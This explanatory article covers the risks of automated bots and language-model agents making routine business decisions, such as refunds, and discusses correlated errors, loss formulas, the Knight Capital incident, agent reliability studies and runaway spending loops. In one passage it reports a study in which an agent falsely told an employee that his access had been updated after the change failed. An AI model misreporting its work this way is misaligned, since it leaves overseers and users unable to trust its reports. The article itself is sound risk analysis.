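# Risks of letting bots make many small decisions through a company's APIs and data streams

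## Small automated decisions inside business systems

Every day, companies make many small decisions, such as whether to refund a late parcel, what to charge for a toaster this afternoon, how many units to reorder, and whether to rent another server for an hour. A micro-decision is a small, routine choice made so often that people cannot review each one. Companies increasingly leave these choices to bots. A bot is any program that decides and acts without a person approving each action, whether it runs on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). An agent is a bot that uses a language model to choose its next step and calls tools to carry it out.

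The risk comes mostly from small errors adding up. A single mistaken refund of $24 is too small to justify paying someone to prevent it. But a bot can repeat the mistake all weekend before anyone checks the total, and lose more money than a clerk could in the same time.

### One refund, step by step

When a customer returns a $24 kettle to a retailer, a warehouse worker scans the parcel, and the scan adds a record to a data stream, a continuous sequence of event records that programs read as they arrive. A refund bot reads the record, then queries the customer database for what the customer paid and how often she has returned things before. It does this through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or an action from another. The bot then decides whether to refund in full, refund in part, refuse, or pass the case to a person. To issue a refund, it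 sends an order number and an amount to a payment company's API. It may receive a confirmation, an error, or no reply within the time it allows. The bot records the outcome and takes the next event.

Each step depends on the one before. If the worker scans the wrong parcel, or the database holds an old price, the bot can follow its instructions correctly and still pay the wrong sum. The payment service cannot catch the mistake, because it receives only an order number and an amount.

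Nothing forces a bot to pause between decisions. If a clerk needs three minutes to process a refund, they can process 160 in an eight-hour shift. A bot that needs two seconds can process 43,200 in 24 hours.

### Rules, models and agents

A refund bot can be a short script with a rule such as "pay in full if the parcel came back within 30 days and the item cost under $50". Anyone can read the rule and predict what the script will do. The same input always gives the same result, so if the rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time.

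A statistical model's decisions are harder to predict. Engineers fit the model to past cases, and it produces a score, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent, which the program compares with a threshold. The same claim normally gets the same score until somebody retrains the model, but nobody can list in advance which claims will score above the threshold. Engineers can measure how often the model erred on past claims, but that error rate applies to new claims only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

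An agent given the same request twice can produce different outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outcomes vary. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, running each model five times on each task. One set simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

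The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall measure is the average across all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. One failure in five runs lowers the score to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. Every model scored low, and the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also altered how often many of the models succeeded.

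Rabanser and colleagues then had a language model search the customer service transcripts for broken rules. Wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although the newest models broke rules much less often than the older ones. The customer service test had only 26 tasks, and the judge was itself a language model, so the results don't give a reliable error rate for a real refund desk. The finding about repeated runs is more reliable, since it comes from counting successes and failures on identical tasks. It means that a firm can't test an agent on a case just once, as it could with a script, because the agent may later fail a case it handled correctly before.

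### Why firms automate, and how many do

Michael Ross, of the London Business School, and James Taylor, who headed a decision-automation company, wrote about managing such systems in "Managing AI Decision-Making Tools" (*Harvard Business Review*, 2021). In a passage that appears in Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 1*, part of a consultancy's series on the article, they argue that micro-decisions by their nature need some automation, especially when there are many of them or the answer is needed immediately. For example, no employee could supply the price on a web page before the shopper leaves.

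Cost is the other obvious motive. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues found that about eight in ten respondents say their organisations pursue efficiency gains from AI. Respondents most often report savings in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, where many micro-decisions are made. Firms also want consistency, which a fixed rule provides even where two clerks might treat the same kettle differently. A firm that replaces its rule with an agent loses some of that consistency.

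Larger firms are more likely to be scaling agents. Among respondents to a McKinsey survey at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent in 2025. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The shares within individual functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a report on the same survey, gives 12 per cent for IT, 11 per cent for knowledge management and 10 per cent for software engineering, with manufacturing last at 3 per cent. Customer refunds belong to none of these functions, and the figure for service operations must lie between 3 and 10 per cent.

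McKinsey's survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Of the respondents who described their own use of AI at work, roughly seven in ten were executives or senior managers, who may know more about what their firm has approved than about what it runs. The survey's definition of an agent also excludes rule scripts and most statistical models, so it misses the older bots that set prices and reorder stock. Deloitte's 2026 survey found that as many as 60 per cent of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, but an executive who asks AI for advice and then decides has not deployed a bot.

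### Services built for slower callers

Many of the services that bots now call were built before the bots, for an employee clicking through a screen or a scheduled job that runs once a night. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) lists assumptions behind such designs, including that the caller knows the exact identifiers, that one request completes one action, that a program may do whatever its user may do, and that an error code is enough explanation. Pan and Hou have a reason to criticize existing designs because they are promoting a replacement, but people who operate APIs describe much the same problems.

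Speed is the clearest risk, and bots don't need a language model to pose it. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lets outside apps read customers' account data with their permission, usually through intermediary firms. In June 2025 it received 1.89 billion such requests, only 13 per cent of them started by customers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). That is an average of about 730 requests a second, most of them with no customer waiting for the result. Kate Prochaska, a managing director at the bank, told a panel covered by Payments Dive that the monthly count had doubled from one billion in 2023, while the number of apps rose from 5,000 to 11,000. On those figures, the average app calls no more often than it used to, and the load doubled because more apps connected.

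JPMorgan had begun to charge for access, so it had a strong incentive to stress the burden, and a trade group for the financial apps replied that customers who often check their apps also add to the traffic. But Prochaska said that callers became more careful once the bank announced its fees, which suggests that much of the calling was habit. At GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the growth comes from AI. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the company set out in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 had concluded that it must prepare for thirty times its current scale. Companies usually protect their systems by limiting how many calls each caller may make.

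A clerk who wants a customer's order history opens one page, but an agent may send many queries to complete one task. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, recorded 44 attempts by an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model at tasks that required data from two separate databases. The agent sent 12.67 queries per attempt on average. Of these, seven explored which tables and columns existed, about four tried out part of an answer, and 1.26 tried the whole of it. In 50 independent attempts at one task, run in parallel with a smaller model, the distinct pieces of work often came to less than 10–20% of the total. Success rates rose with the number of requests, so an agent's developers have a reason to allow them. The exact average will not carry over to other systems, because o3 is now an old model and hints about where the data lay cut the figure to 10.38. Existing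 databases are also poorly suited to this pattern. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) points out that their designers tuned them for either long analytical queries or frequent short transactions, and bursts of small exploratory queries resemble neither.

Extra reads use some of the retailer's computing time, but an extra call to the payment API costs it a refund. If the confirmation of the kettle refund gets lost, the bot cannot tell whether the money went out. If it calls again, the customer may receive two refunds, totaling $48.

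Pinecone, a company that sells a database service to AI developers, says that a person whose access key fails reads the error message, checks what they pasted and works out the problem, while an agent has only the text that the API returns and guesses when that text is vague. Pinecone gave an agent a key to its service, no documentation, and the task of storing a few documents and finding the most relevant one. All three trials succeeded, with a median of six rounds through the model before the first successful call. In two of them, the agent spent nearly half its rounds learning from bare error messages how to phrase a call. In the other, a search made straight after storing the documents returned nothing, with no warning, until the agent tried again.

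Pinecone itself calls three runs a smoke test, but the empty search still matters because a refund bot that looks for the refund it has just made and finds nothing has an apparently good reason to pay again. However, when Rabanser and colleagues injected failed calls and timeouts into their tests at a rate of one in five, most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. Their score counts finished tasks but not the extra calls an agent needed to finish them.

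Amounts raise a similar problem. A clerk would stop before refunding $2,400 for a kettle, even if the software allowed it. A payment service that checks only whether the order number exists and the amount has the right format will pay. In SiliconANGLE's *Weak API controls are one of the biggest threats* (2026), the head of security at Postman, a company that sells tools for building APIs, makes the general point that API designers counted on a developer's judgment.

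Quotas tied to employees weaken less noticeably. Suppose the retailer lets each of its 20 clerks refund $500 a day. Headcount then limits the whole firm to $10,000 a day, even if nobody has written that limit down. A bot working under one clerk's account reaches the cap within a minute, at the 21st kettle, and somebody will probably raise or remove the cap. If the engineers instead start more copies of the bot, each with its own account, the firm's total limit rises with every copy. Pan and Hou propose a separate layer of permissions that fixes what the tool may do, regardless of what its user may do. Limits on the value of refunds serve the same purpose.

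Comparing refunds with returned goods each midnight was an adequate check when clerks issued the refunds, because clerks are slow. A clerk who misreads the policy in the morning will have made at most 160 mistakes by then, but a bot may have made tens of thousands, and many of the payments will already have reached customers' accounts.

### Four ways to divide the work

How much a firm has to worry about these risks depends on the role it gives people in the decisions. Ross and Taylor distinguish four arrangements and compare the problem to designing a driverless car. A car with no steering wheel is simple in concept, because the passenger names a destination and has no further control. If the car has a wheel, its designers must decide when the driver might want to intervene, how much notice to give and what information to show.

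With a *human in the loop*, a person makes or approves each decision using what the program provides. Blue Polaris built such a system for a client's supplier managers, who used it to decide which suppliers to call that week and why. At the retailer, a clerk would see a suggested refund and click to approve it. The program would then not be a bot, strictly speaking, and the clerk's pace would limit the damage but also eliminate most of the savings.

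Blue Polaris most often sees its clients involve people only for exceptions, an arrangement described in *Human in the Loop For Exceptions*. In its example, a lender's software verifies many kinds of income by itself. When it cannot verify one, it asks an employee about that income alone, then reruns the rest of the automated decision with the answer. The consultancy dislikes the cruder version, in which the program recommends a decision and a person may override it, because the person has to decide in a hurry and cannot look into each part. Under the exceptions arrangement, the refund bot would refund the kettle by itself and ask a clerk only whether the scratched one in the next parcel counts as damaged. This works as long as the program can identify its own hard cases. It would not refer a stale price to a clerk, because a stale price looks like any other price.

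A *human on the loop* does not take part in individual decisions, but reviews the system's records and adjusts it. Firms choose this arrangement when decisions must be made faster than a person can make them, or when the whole channel is automated. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 3* describes an insurer whose software suggested further products to sales agents during customer conversations, while the marketing department studied how the software chose its offers and adjusted it accordingly. A poor suggestion there means a missed sale, but a refund manager who reviews yesterday's records the same way sees refunds only after the money has been paid out.

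With the *human out of the loop*, people set objectives and let the system decide how to meet them. The retailer might tell its bot to keep refunds below 2 per cent of sales without letting complaints rise, but it would not know in advance which customers would be affected. Blue Polaris' *Human out of the loop* gives automated bidding as its business example and adds that large, regulated companies seldom give systems this much freedom.

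Ross and Taylor hold that each arrangement suits different situations. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, proposes choosing among them by how ambiguous and how risky a decision is. A refund for a $24 kettle is low on both, so a manager could reasonably let the bot issue it without human involvement. But that choice would apply to all the refunds the bot makes, which might number 43,200 in the next 24 hours, and if the bot has the price wrong, it may repeat the error in every one.

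## How small errors become large losses

The total cost of a refund bot's errors is the number of decisions it makes each day, multiplied by the share it gets wrong, the average cost of an error and the number of days it runs before somebody stops it. This total is hard to predict because a bot's errors tend to occur together. A retailer can lose a steady, tolerable sum each day for months and then lose nearly three weeks' worth in one day.

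### The exposure formula

The expected loss over any period is the number of decisions, times the error rate, times the loss per error. Suppose a retailer's bot decides 20,000 refund requests a day, worth $40 each, and wrongly approves 0.5 per cent of them. The retailer loses $4,000 a day on 100 wrong refunds, which it may accept as it accepts some shoplifting. Then an engineer changes the rule for late parcels, and the error rate across all requests rises to 10 per cent. The retailer now loses $80,000 a day on 2,000 wrong refunds, or $560,000 if nobody notices for a week.

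Exposure is the loss that can build up before somebody stops a failing bot:

exposure = decisions per hour × error rate × loss per error × hours until the bot stops

| Error rate | Loss in one hour | Loss in one day | Loss in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $167 | $4,000 | $28,000 |
| 10% | $3,333 | $80,000 | $560,000 |

The hours run from the first wrong action to the last. They include the detection delay, or the time until a person or system notices the first wrong action, and the time staff need to halt the bot. A retailer that finds the faulty rule only when it closes its books after 30 days loses $2.4 million. If an alarm goes off and staff stop the bot within the hour, the same rule costs $3,333.

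For simplicity, the $40 figure assumes that every error is an overpayment and that the retailer recovers none of the money. If it recovers a quarter, the exposure falls by a quarter. The loss from a wrongly refused refund is harder to estimate because it falls first on the customer and only later on the retailer, through complaints and lost sales. The formula also assumes that a failing bot makes as many decisions per hour as a working one, but some faults make a bot act repeatedly on a case it has already finished, which increases the number of decisions per hour as well.

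### Why the errors arrive together

A manager who knows that a bot averages 100 errors a day still can't tell how many it will make on a bad day, because that depends on whether the errors are independent. Let *N* be the number of decisions in a day and *p* the chance that any one of them is wrong. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, each decision has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). When errors are independent, these variances add up, so the daily error count has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*), which is 99.5 in the example. The standard deviation is the square root, about 10, so nearly every day would bring between 70 and 130 errors.

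Correlated errors are errors that occur together because many decisions share one cause, such as the same model, rule or input. Let *c* be the correlation between any two errors. It is 0 if one wrong refund gives no information about whether another is wrong, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. Each pair of different decisions now adds *c* × *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and there are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. The total is:

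variance of the error count = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*c*]

With 20,000 decisions there are almost 400 million ordered pairs, so even a very small correlation has a large effect. At *c* = 0.01 the bracket is about 201, and the standard deviation rises from 10 errors a day to about 141, while the average stays at 100.

Daily errors average 100 with a standard deviation of 141, and no day can have fewer than zero, so most days must be slightly better than average and a few far worse. For example, suppose the bot gets 0.45 per cent of decisions wrong on ordinary days, and on two days a year it runs a faulty rule that gets 10 per cent wrong. This gives a correlation of about 0.01. The retailer sees around 90 errors on 363 days and 2,000 on each of the other two. An analyst who studied the bot during an ordinary month would find no correlation, and might conclude that the bot could hardly lose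 more than $5,000 in a day.

Human clerks would spread the same risk across 125 people, each handling 160 of the 20,000 refunds in a shift. Clerks also misread rules and have bad days. If each clerk's errors are correlated at 0.01 but are independent of other clerks' errors, the bracket covers 160 decisions at a time and equals 2.59. The standard deviation for the whole department is then about 16 errors, against 141 for the bot. A clerk who misreads the rule and gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong pays 16 wrong refunds, or $640, a day.

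A badly worded memo can mislead all 125 clerks, so their errors are not fully independent. But some clerks will ask what the memo means, and some will remember how the old rule worked. By contrast, every copy of a bot applies the new rule in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, summarizes earlier theory that errors become perfectly correlated when several institutions use the same model. That claim is too strong for refunds, because a rule that mishandles late parcels may treat scratched kettles correctly. The correlation is close to perfect among late parcels and much lower across all refunds.

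Having a second copy of the model check the first may not catch such errors, because copies tend to get the same questions wrong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency by giving four small models sets of 50 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The average error correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of two different models. These figures compare two agents answering one question, whereas *c* above compares two different refunds, but the same bracketed term appears in the formula for agents. *N* agents with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to only *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. At the correlation of 0.70 found in the paper's simulated market, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents.

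Raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not make the group more accurate than a single copy. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, the training step that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the numbers may be inflated because the models are small and the questions test popular misconceptions. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on the analyst's assumptions about independence and choice of models and questions. A retailer therefore can't apply this study's figure of 0.68 to its own refunds, but it can expect a second copy of the same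 model to miss many of the first one's errors.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs made trades that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, investigated and settled the case with an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

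The program was a router called SMARS. It split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges as shares became available. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the function once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have sent orders indefinitely if switched on.

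In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail customers' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had activated it. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. The flag therefore started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

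The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the router processed some orders meant for pre-market trading. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly while the eighth sent orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits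 or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders that reached those servers then started Power Peg there too, and the losses grew faster.

The defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. Its trading also moved prices against other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

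By the exposure formula, Knight lost about $115 per trade and $10 million per minute. These averages are rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions. But they show that the 45-minute duration mattered a great deal, and that a manager could have learned little from the number of customer orders. A limit on the total value of outstanding orders would have stopped the router early, whatever the cause of the fault. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

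Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. It corrected that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. According to an SEC press release (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the larger trading loss that followed, the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of that loss.

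### Twenty successes in a row

Knight's router had a fixed fault that the same kind of order triggered every time. An agent's results vary from run to run, so a firm needs to know how often it succeeds many times in a row. If an agent handles 98 per cent of refunds correctly and its runs are independent, the chance that it gets 20 in a row right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so about one batch of 20 in three will contain at least one error.

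That calculation is right for 20 unrelated refunds, but it can be wrong for 20 attempts at the same refund. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the 20th power must be applied to each task's own success rate, not to an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 98 per cent of refund types and always fails on the other 2 per cent. Its average success rate is 98 per cent, and its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a randomly chosen type is also 98 per cent. For other agents with the same average, that chance can be as low as 67 per cent, and only repeated tests of the same tasks can show where in that range an agent falls.

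*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on office work. The researchers, from Microsoft and several universities, wrote 507 tasks for fictional businesses, including a retailer, an insurer and a bank. In each run, the agent talks to a customer or employee played by a language model, consults a policy document, and uses tools to read and change the company's databases. The run passes only if a program finds that the databases contain every required change and no others. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table shows four of the 18 models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.

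| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass rate of 66.5 per cent would have produced 20 straight passes on about three tasks in 10,000, so probably on none of the 507. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, with about 62 per cent of its failed runs on the 106 tasks it never passed. For Kimi-K3, 14 per cent of failed runs were on tasks it never passed.

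An agent that always fails certain tasks poses a different risk from one whose failures are scattered. Testing each task once will reveal every task that an agent always fails. But if the firm leaves one of those tasks untested and a sale brings in thousands of such cases, the agent will get them all wrong. An agent with scattered failures is less likely to fail a whole batch, but one trial per task will miss many of the tasks it sometimes fails. Retrying doesn't reliably help with consistent failures. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts.

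Li and colleagues' tasks are harder than a simple refund. The retail tasks needed 4.4 actions on average under a 945-word policy, and Claude Opus 5 passed 81 per cent of its retail runs. The length of the tasks probably accounts for some of the difficulty. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found across 23,392 runs that reliability fell faster than tasks grew in complexity. A firm that gives an agent only short, standard refunds should therefore see far fewer errors than these tests suggest.

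The way the failures looked from outside carries over better. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81 per cent of them, the agent had changed something in a database and ended the conversation normally. In one run, an employee asked for permission to edit records that he could only read. The access system returned an error, but the agent told him that it had updated his access. The firm's logs would show a finished request and a satisfied employee. Failures like this take longer to detect, because nobody has a reason to look at them unless the firm checks samples of finished work.

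Agents also vary more in the values they pass to tools than in the tools they choose. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of six models on 19 tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for passing the same values to them, where 1 means identical. A different value isn't necessarily wrong, but in a refund, one of those values is the amount. A monitor that checks only whether the agent called the refund tool at the right point would miss a refund of $240 for a $24 kettle.

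Firms can also overestimate the precision of their tests. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. An analyst who treated the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would report a margin of error about a third of the correct one. The correct margin is wider because attempts at the same task share its difficulty, which creates the correlation in the variance formula. A firm that wants to know how an agent will handle next month's refunds therefore learns more from testing new kinds of refund than from repeating old ones.

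### When the bot errs less often than the staff

Clerks make mistakes too, and replacing them with a bot that makes fewer can reduce average losses even if the bot occasionally has a bad week. Suppose the 125 clerks get 1 per cent of refunds wrong, losing the retailer $8,000 a day, and the bot gets 0.5 per cent wrong, losing it $4,000. A week with the faulty rule costs the retailer $504,000 more than the clerks' mistakes would have cost that week, and it recovers the difference in 126 ordinary days with the bot. Even before counting saved wages, the retailer therefore loses less on average with the bot, unless such weeks come more often than about every four and a half months.

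The bot's worst days are far worse than the clerks'. If the clerks make mistakes independently, they will rarely lose more than $11,000 in a day. The bot loses $80,000 on a day with the faulty rule, and $800,000 if a fault makes every refund wrong. It can lose even more if it also pays the same refund repeatedly, as Knight's router repeated its orders.

A bot's errors are easier to correct than those of 125 clerks, because an engineer who repairs the rule repairs every later decision, while a manager would have to retrain each clerk. A sudden jump from 100 errors to 2,000 is also easier to spot than a slow decline in one clerk's work. These advantages depend on somebody counting the errors and on the repair being right. Knight Capital's staff saw the position growing, but their repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

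Average error rates are a poor guide to the worst days. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent would still have a good average. They also found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. A retailer that upgrades to a more accurate model shouldn't assume that its worst day will improve as much.

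*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result in economic theory by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which shows that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judges would. The paper also notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A retailer could divide its refunds between two such models. If one fails, it handles only half of the refunds, and the bad day costs about $42,000 instead of $80,000. The average loss stays the same, but the retailer has twice as many systems that can fail, and it must maintain both and explain to customers why two identical returns received different answers. The split also would not protect against a wrong price in the database that both models read.

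A bot that is the better choice on average can still be the more dangerous one, depending on how large a loss the firm can survive. A large retailer can absorb a $560,000 loss in a week. After its losses, Knight had serious trouble meeting its capital requirements, and its parent company merged with another trading firm within a year.

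## Agents that repeat paid calls, and spending limits

An agent stuck on a failed step may repeat it thousands of times in an hour, and the company running the agent pays for every repetition. Language model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and an agent calls its model at least once for each step. A retailer's refund agent can therefore run up a large bill without issuing any refunds.

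### How a loop starts and why each attempt costs more

Suppose an agent has to match last month's refunds with the payments that left the bank. One refund has no date. The agent passes the record to a date-formatting tool, which returns "invalid input".

That message doesn't show whether another attempt could succeed. If the tool had failed because a server was busy, a retry a minute later would make sense, although many programs retrying at once can overload the server. But an empty date will fail every time. A script would skip the record or stop, as programmed. An agent's model receives an unfinished task followed by an error, and trying another date format is a plausible continuation. When that fails too, the model may pick a third format or search another table. Unless the developers set a stopping condition, such as a limit of three failed attempts per record, the agent can go on indefinitely.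 A rule that blocks exact repeats will miss many of these loops, because each attempt may differ slightly from the one before.

The attempts also become more expensive. A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the program that runs the agent usually sends the full history every time, including all the earlier attempts and error messages. If the history starts at *s* tokens and each attempt adds *a* tokens, attempt number *k* sends *s* + (*k* − 1)*a* tokens. At a price of *p* per token, *n* attempts cost:

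total = *p*[*ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2]

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of attempts. The table's assumptions are a starting history of 4,000 tokens, 1,000 more tokens with each attempt, and a price of $3 per million tokens.

| Attempts | Cost of the last attempt | Total cost | Total if the history did not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.04 | $0.26 | $0.12 |
| 100 | $0.31 | $16.05 | $1.20 |
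| 500 | $1.51 | $380.25 | $6.00 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 100 multiplies the cost by about 63. This calculation leaves out the charge for text the model writes and the discounts some providers give on recently processed text. The history also stops growing when it reaches the maximum length the model can read. The program then has to end the run or shorten the history, and if it removes the early failures, the agent may try the same things again.

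### The accounting agent

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes one such loop in a case study in *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026). According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The loop, which involved no attacker, generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

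Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives further details, which he attributes to Mandiant's report. The firm was a global financial-services provider that used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came to a corrupted null value (a damaged empty field), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to force a correction. Churchill's account is second-hand, and he is using it to argue for hard spending ceilings at a time when his own company runs agents, but the sequence he describes is ordinary.

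The average call cost about $3.33, and the agent made more than four calls a second. An agent that waited for each reply before sending the next call would struggle to keep up that pace with such expensive calls, so the loop probably set off several at once. This fits Churchill's description of each attempt as a burst. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* covers research by the data security company Forcepoint, which warns that one simple request can lead to tens or hundreds of operations.

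At that pace the firm was losing at least $830 a minute. A $100 budget for the task would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, or seven seconds. Churchill also suggests capping the rate of calls, and gives 200 calls as an example of where the cap might stop a runaway agent, which would have kept the bill to about $670. Either limit would have stopped the agent even if no one knew about the damaged field.

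### How often agents overspend

A single case can't show whether such loops are common. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, looked for more in the fault reports that users of open-source software post publicly on GitHub. He chose agent-building projects that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a cost or token limit or had a report of runaway spending. He then searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept 110 of the 167 candidate entries. These came from 21 projects and dated from 2023 to April 2026.

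Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns, in which a user reported unexpected costs and included evidence. In another 28, the software's maintainers acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for a limit and five unclear cases.

A second person, who had not seen Khan's labels, classified the entries again as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. The two agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa:

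*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The result was 0.837, which is high. However, Khan made the split that yields 63 confirmed overruns separately, using different categories, so the second rater's work supports the labels more than that count.

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries across 12 software frameworks. Another 22 entries involved costs that users could not see properly, 13 involved uncontrolled growth in the text sent to the model, 12 involved the lack of any overall budget, and 11 involved work divided among several agents. The raters agreed only moderately on these groups (kappa = 0.44). They identified two groups reliably, but neither was retry loops. The search terms probably also favoured loops. Retry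 loops are therefore more safely described as a recurring cause than as the main one.

The catalog can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan looked for failures and left out closed commercial products. To test whether his choice of projects had created the pattern, he examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems. Twelve had possible cases, and the main causes recurred. Only one person classified those cases, often from a title and first comment, so this check is weaker than the main study. Together, the two searches suggest that overruns are not confined to a few projects, but a retailer could not use them to estimate its own risk of an overrun.

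Most of the sums are far below $50,000. The most severe confirmed incident cost one user about $2,150. A loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cost another user $235 in four days. The loop was in compaction, the step that condenses the agent's history to make room for more. The maintainers of another framework decided against truncating an agent's past steps because they feared it would introduce unnoticed errors.

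Some safeguards in the catalog failed or added to the cost. One framework did not enforce its token limit on each pass through the loop. A component that observed an agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. Maintainers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but by then a user had already paid for them.

### Alerts, reservations and account caps

A firm can react to spending after a call, set money aside before it, or rely on its provider to cut off the account.

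| Control | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after the call | Once the cost or the call appears in a record | The agent keeps spending until somebody or something responds |
| Reservation before the call | Before each request leaves the firm's program | A low estimate, or a call that bypasses the program, defeats it |
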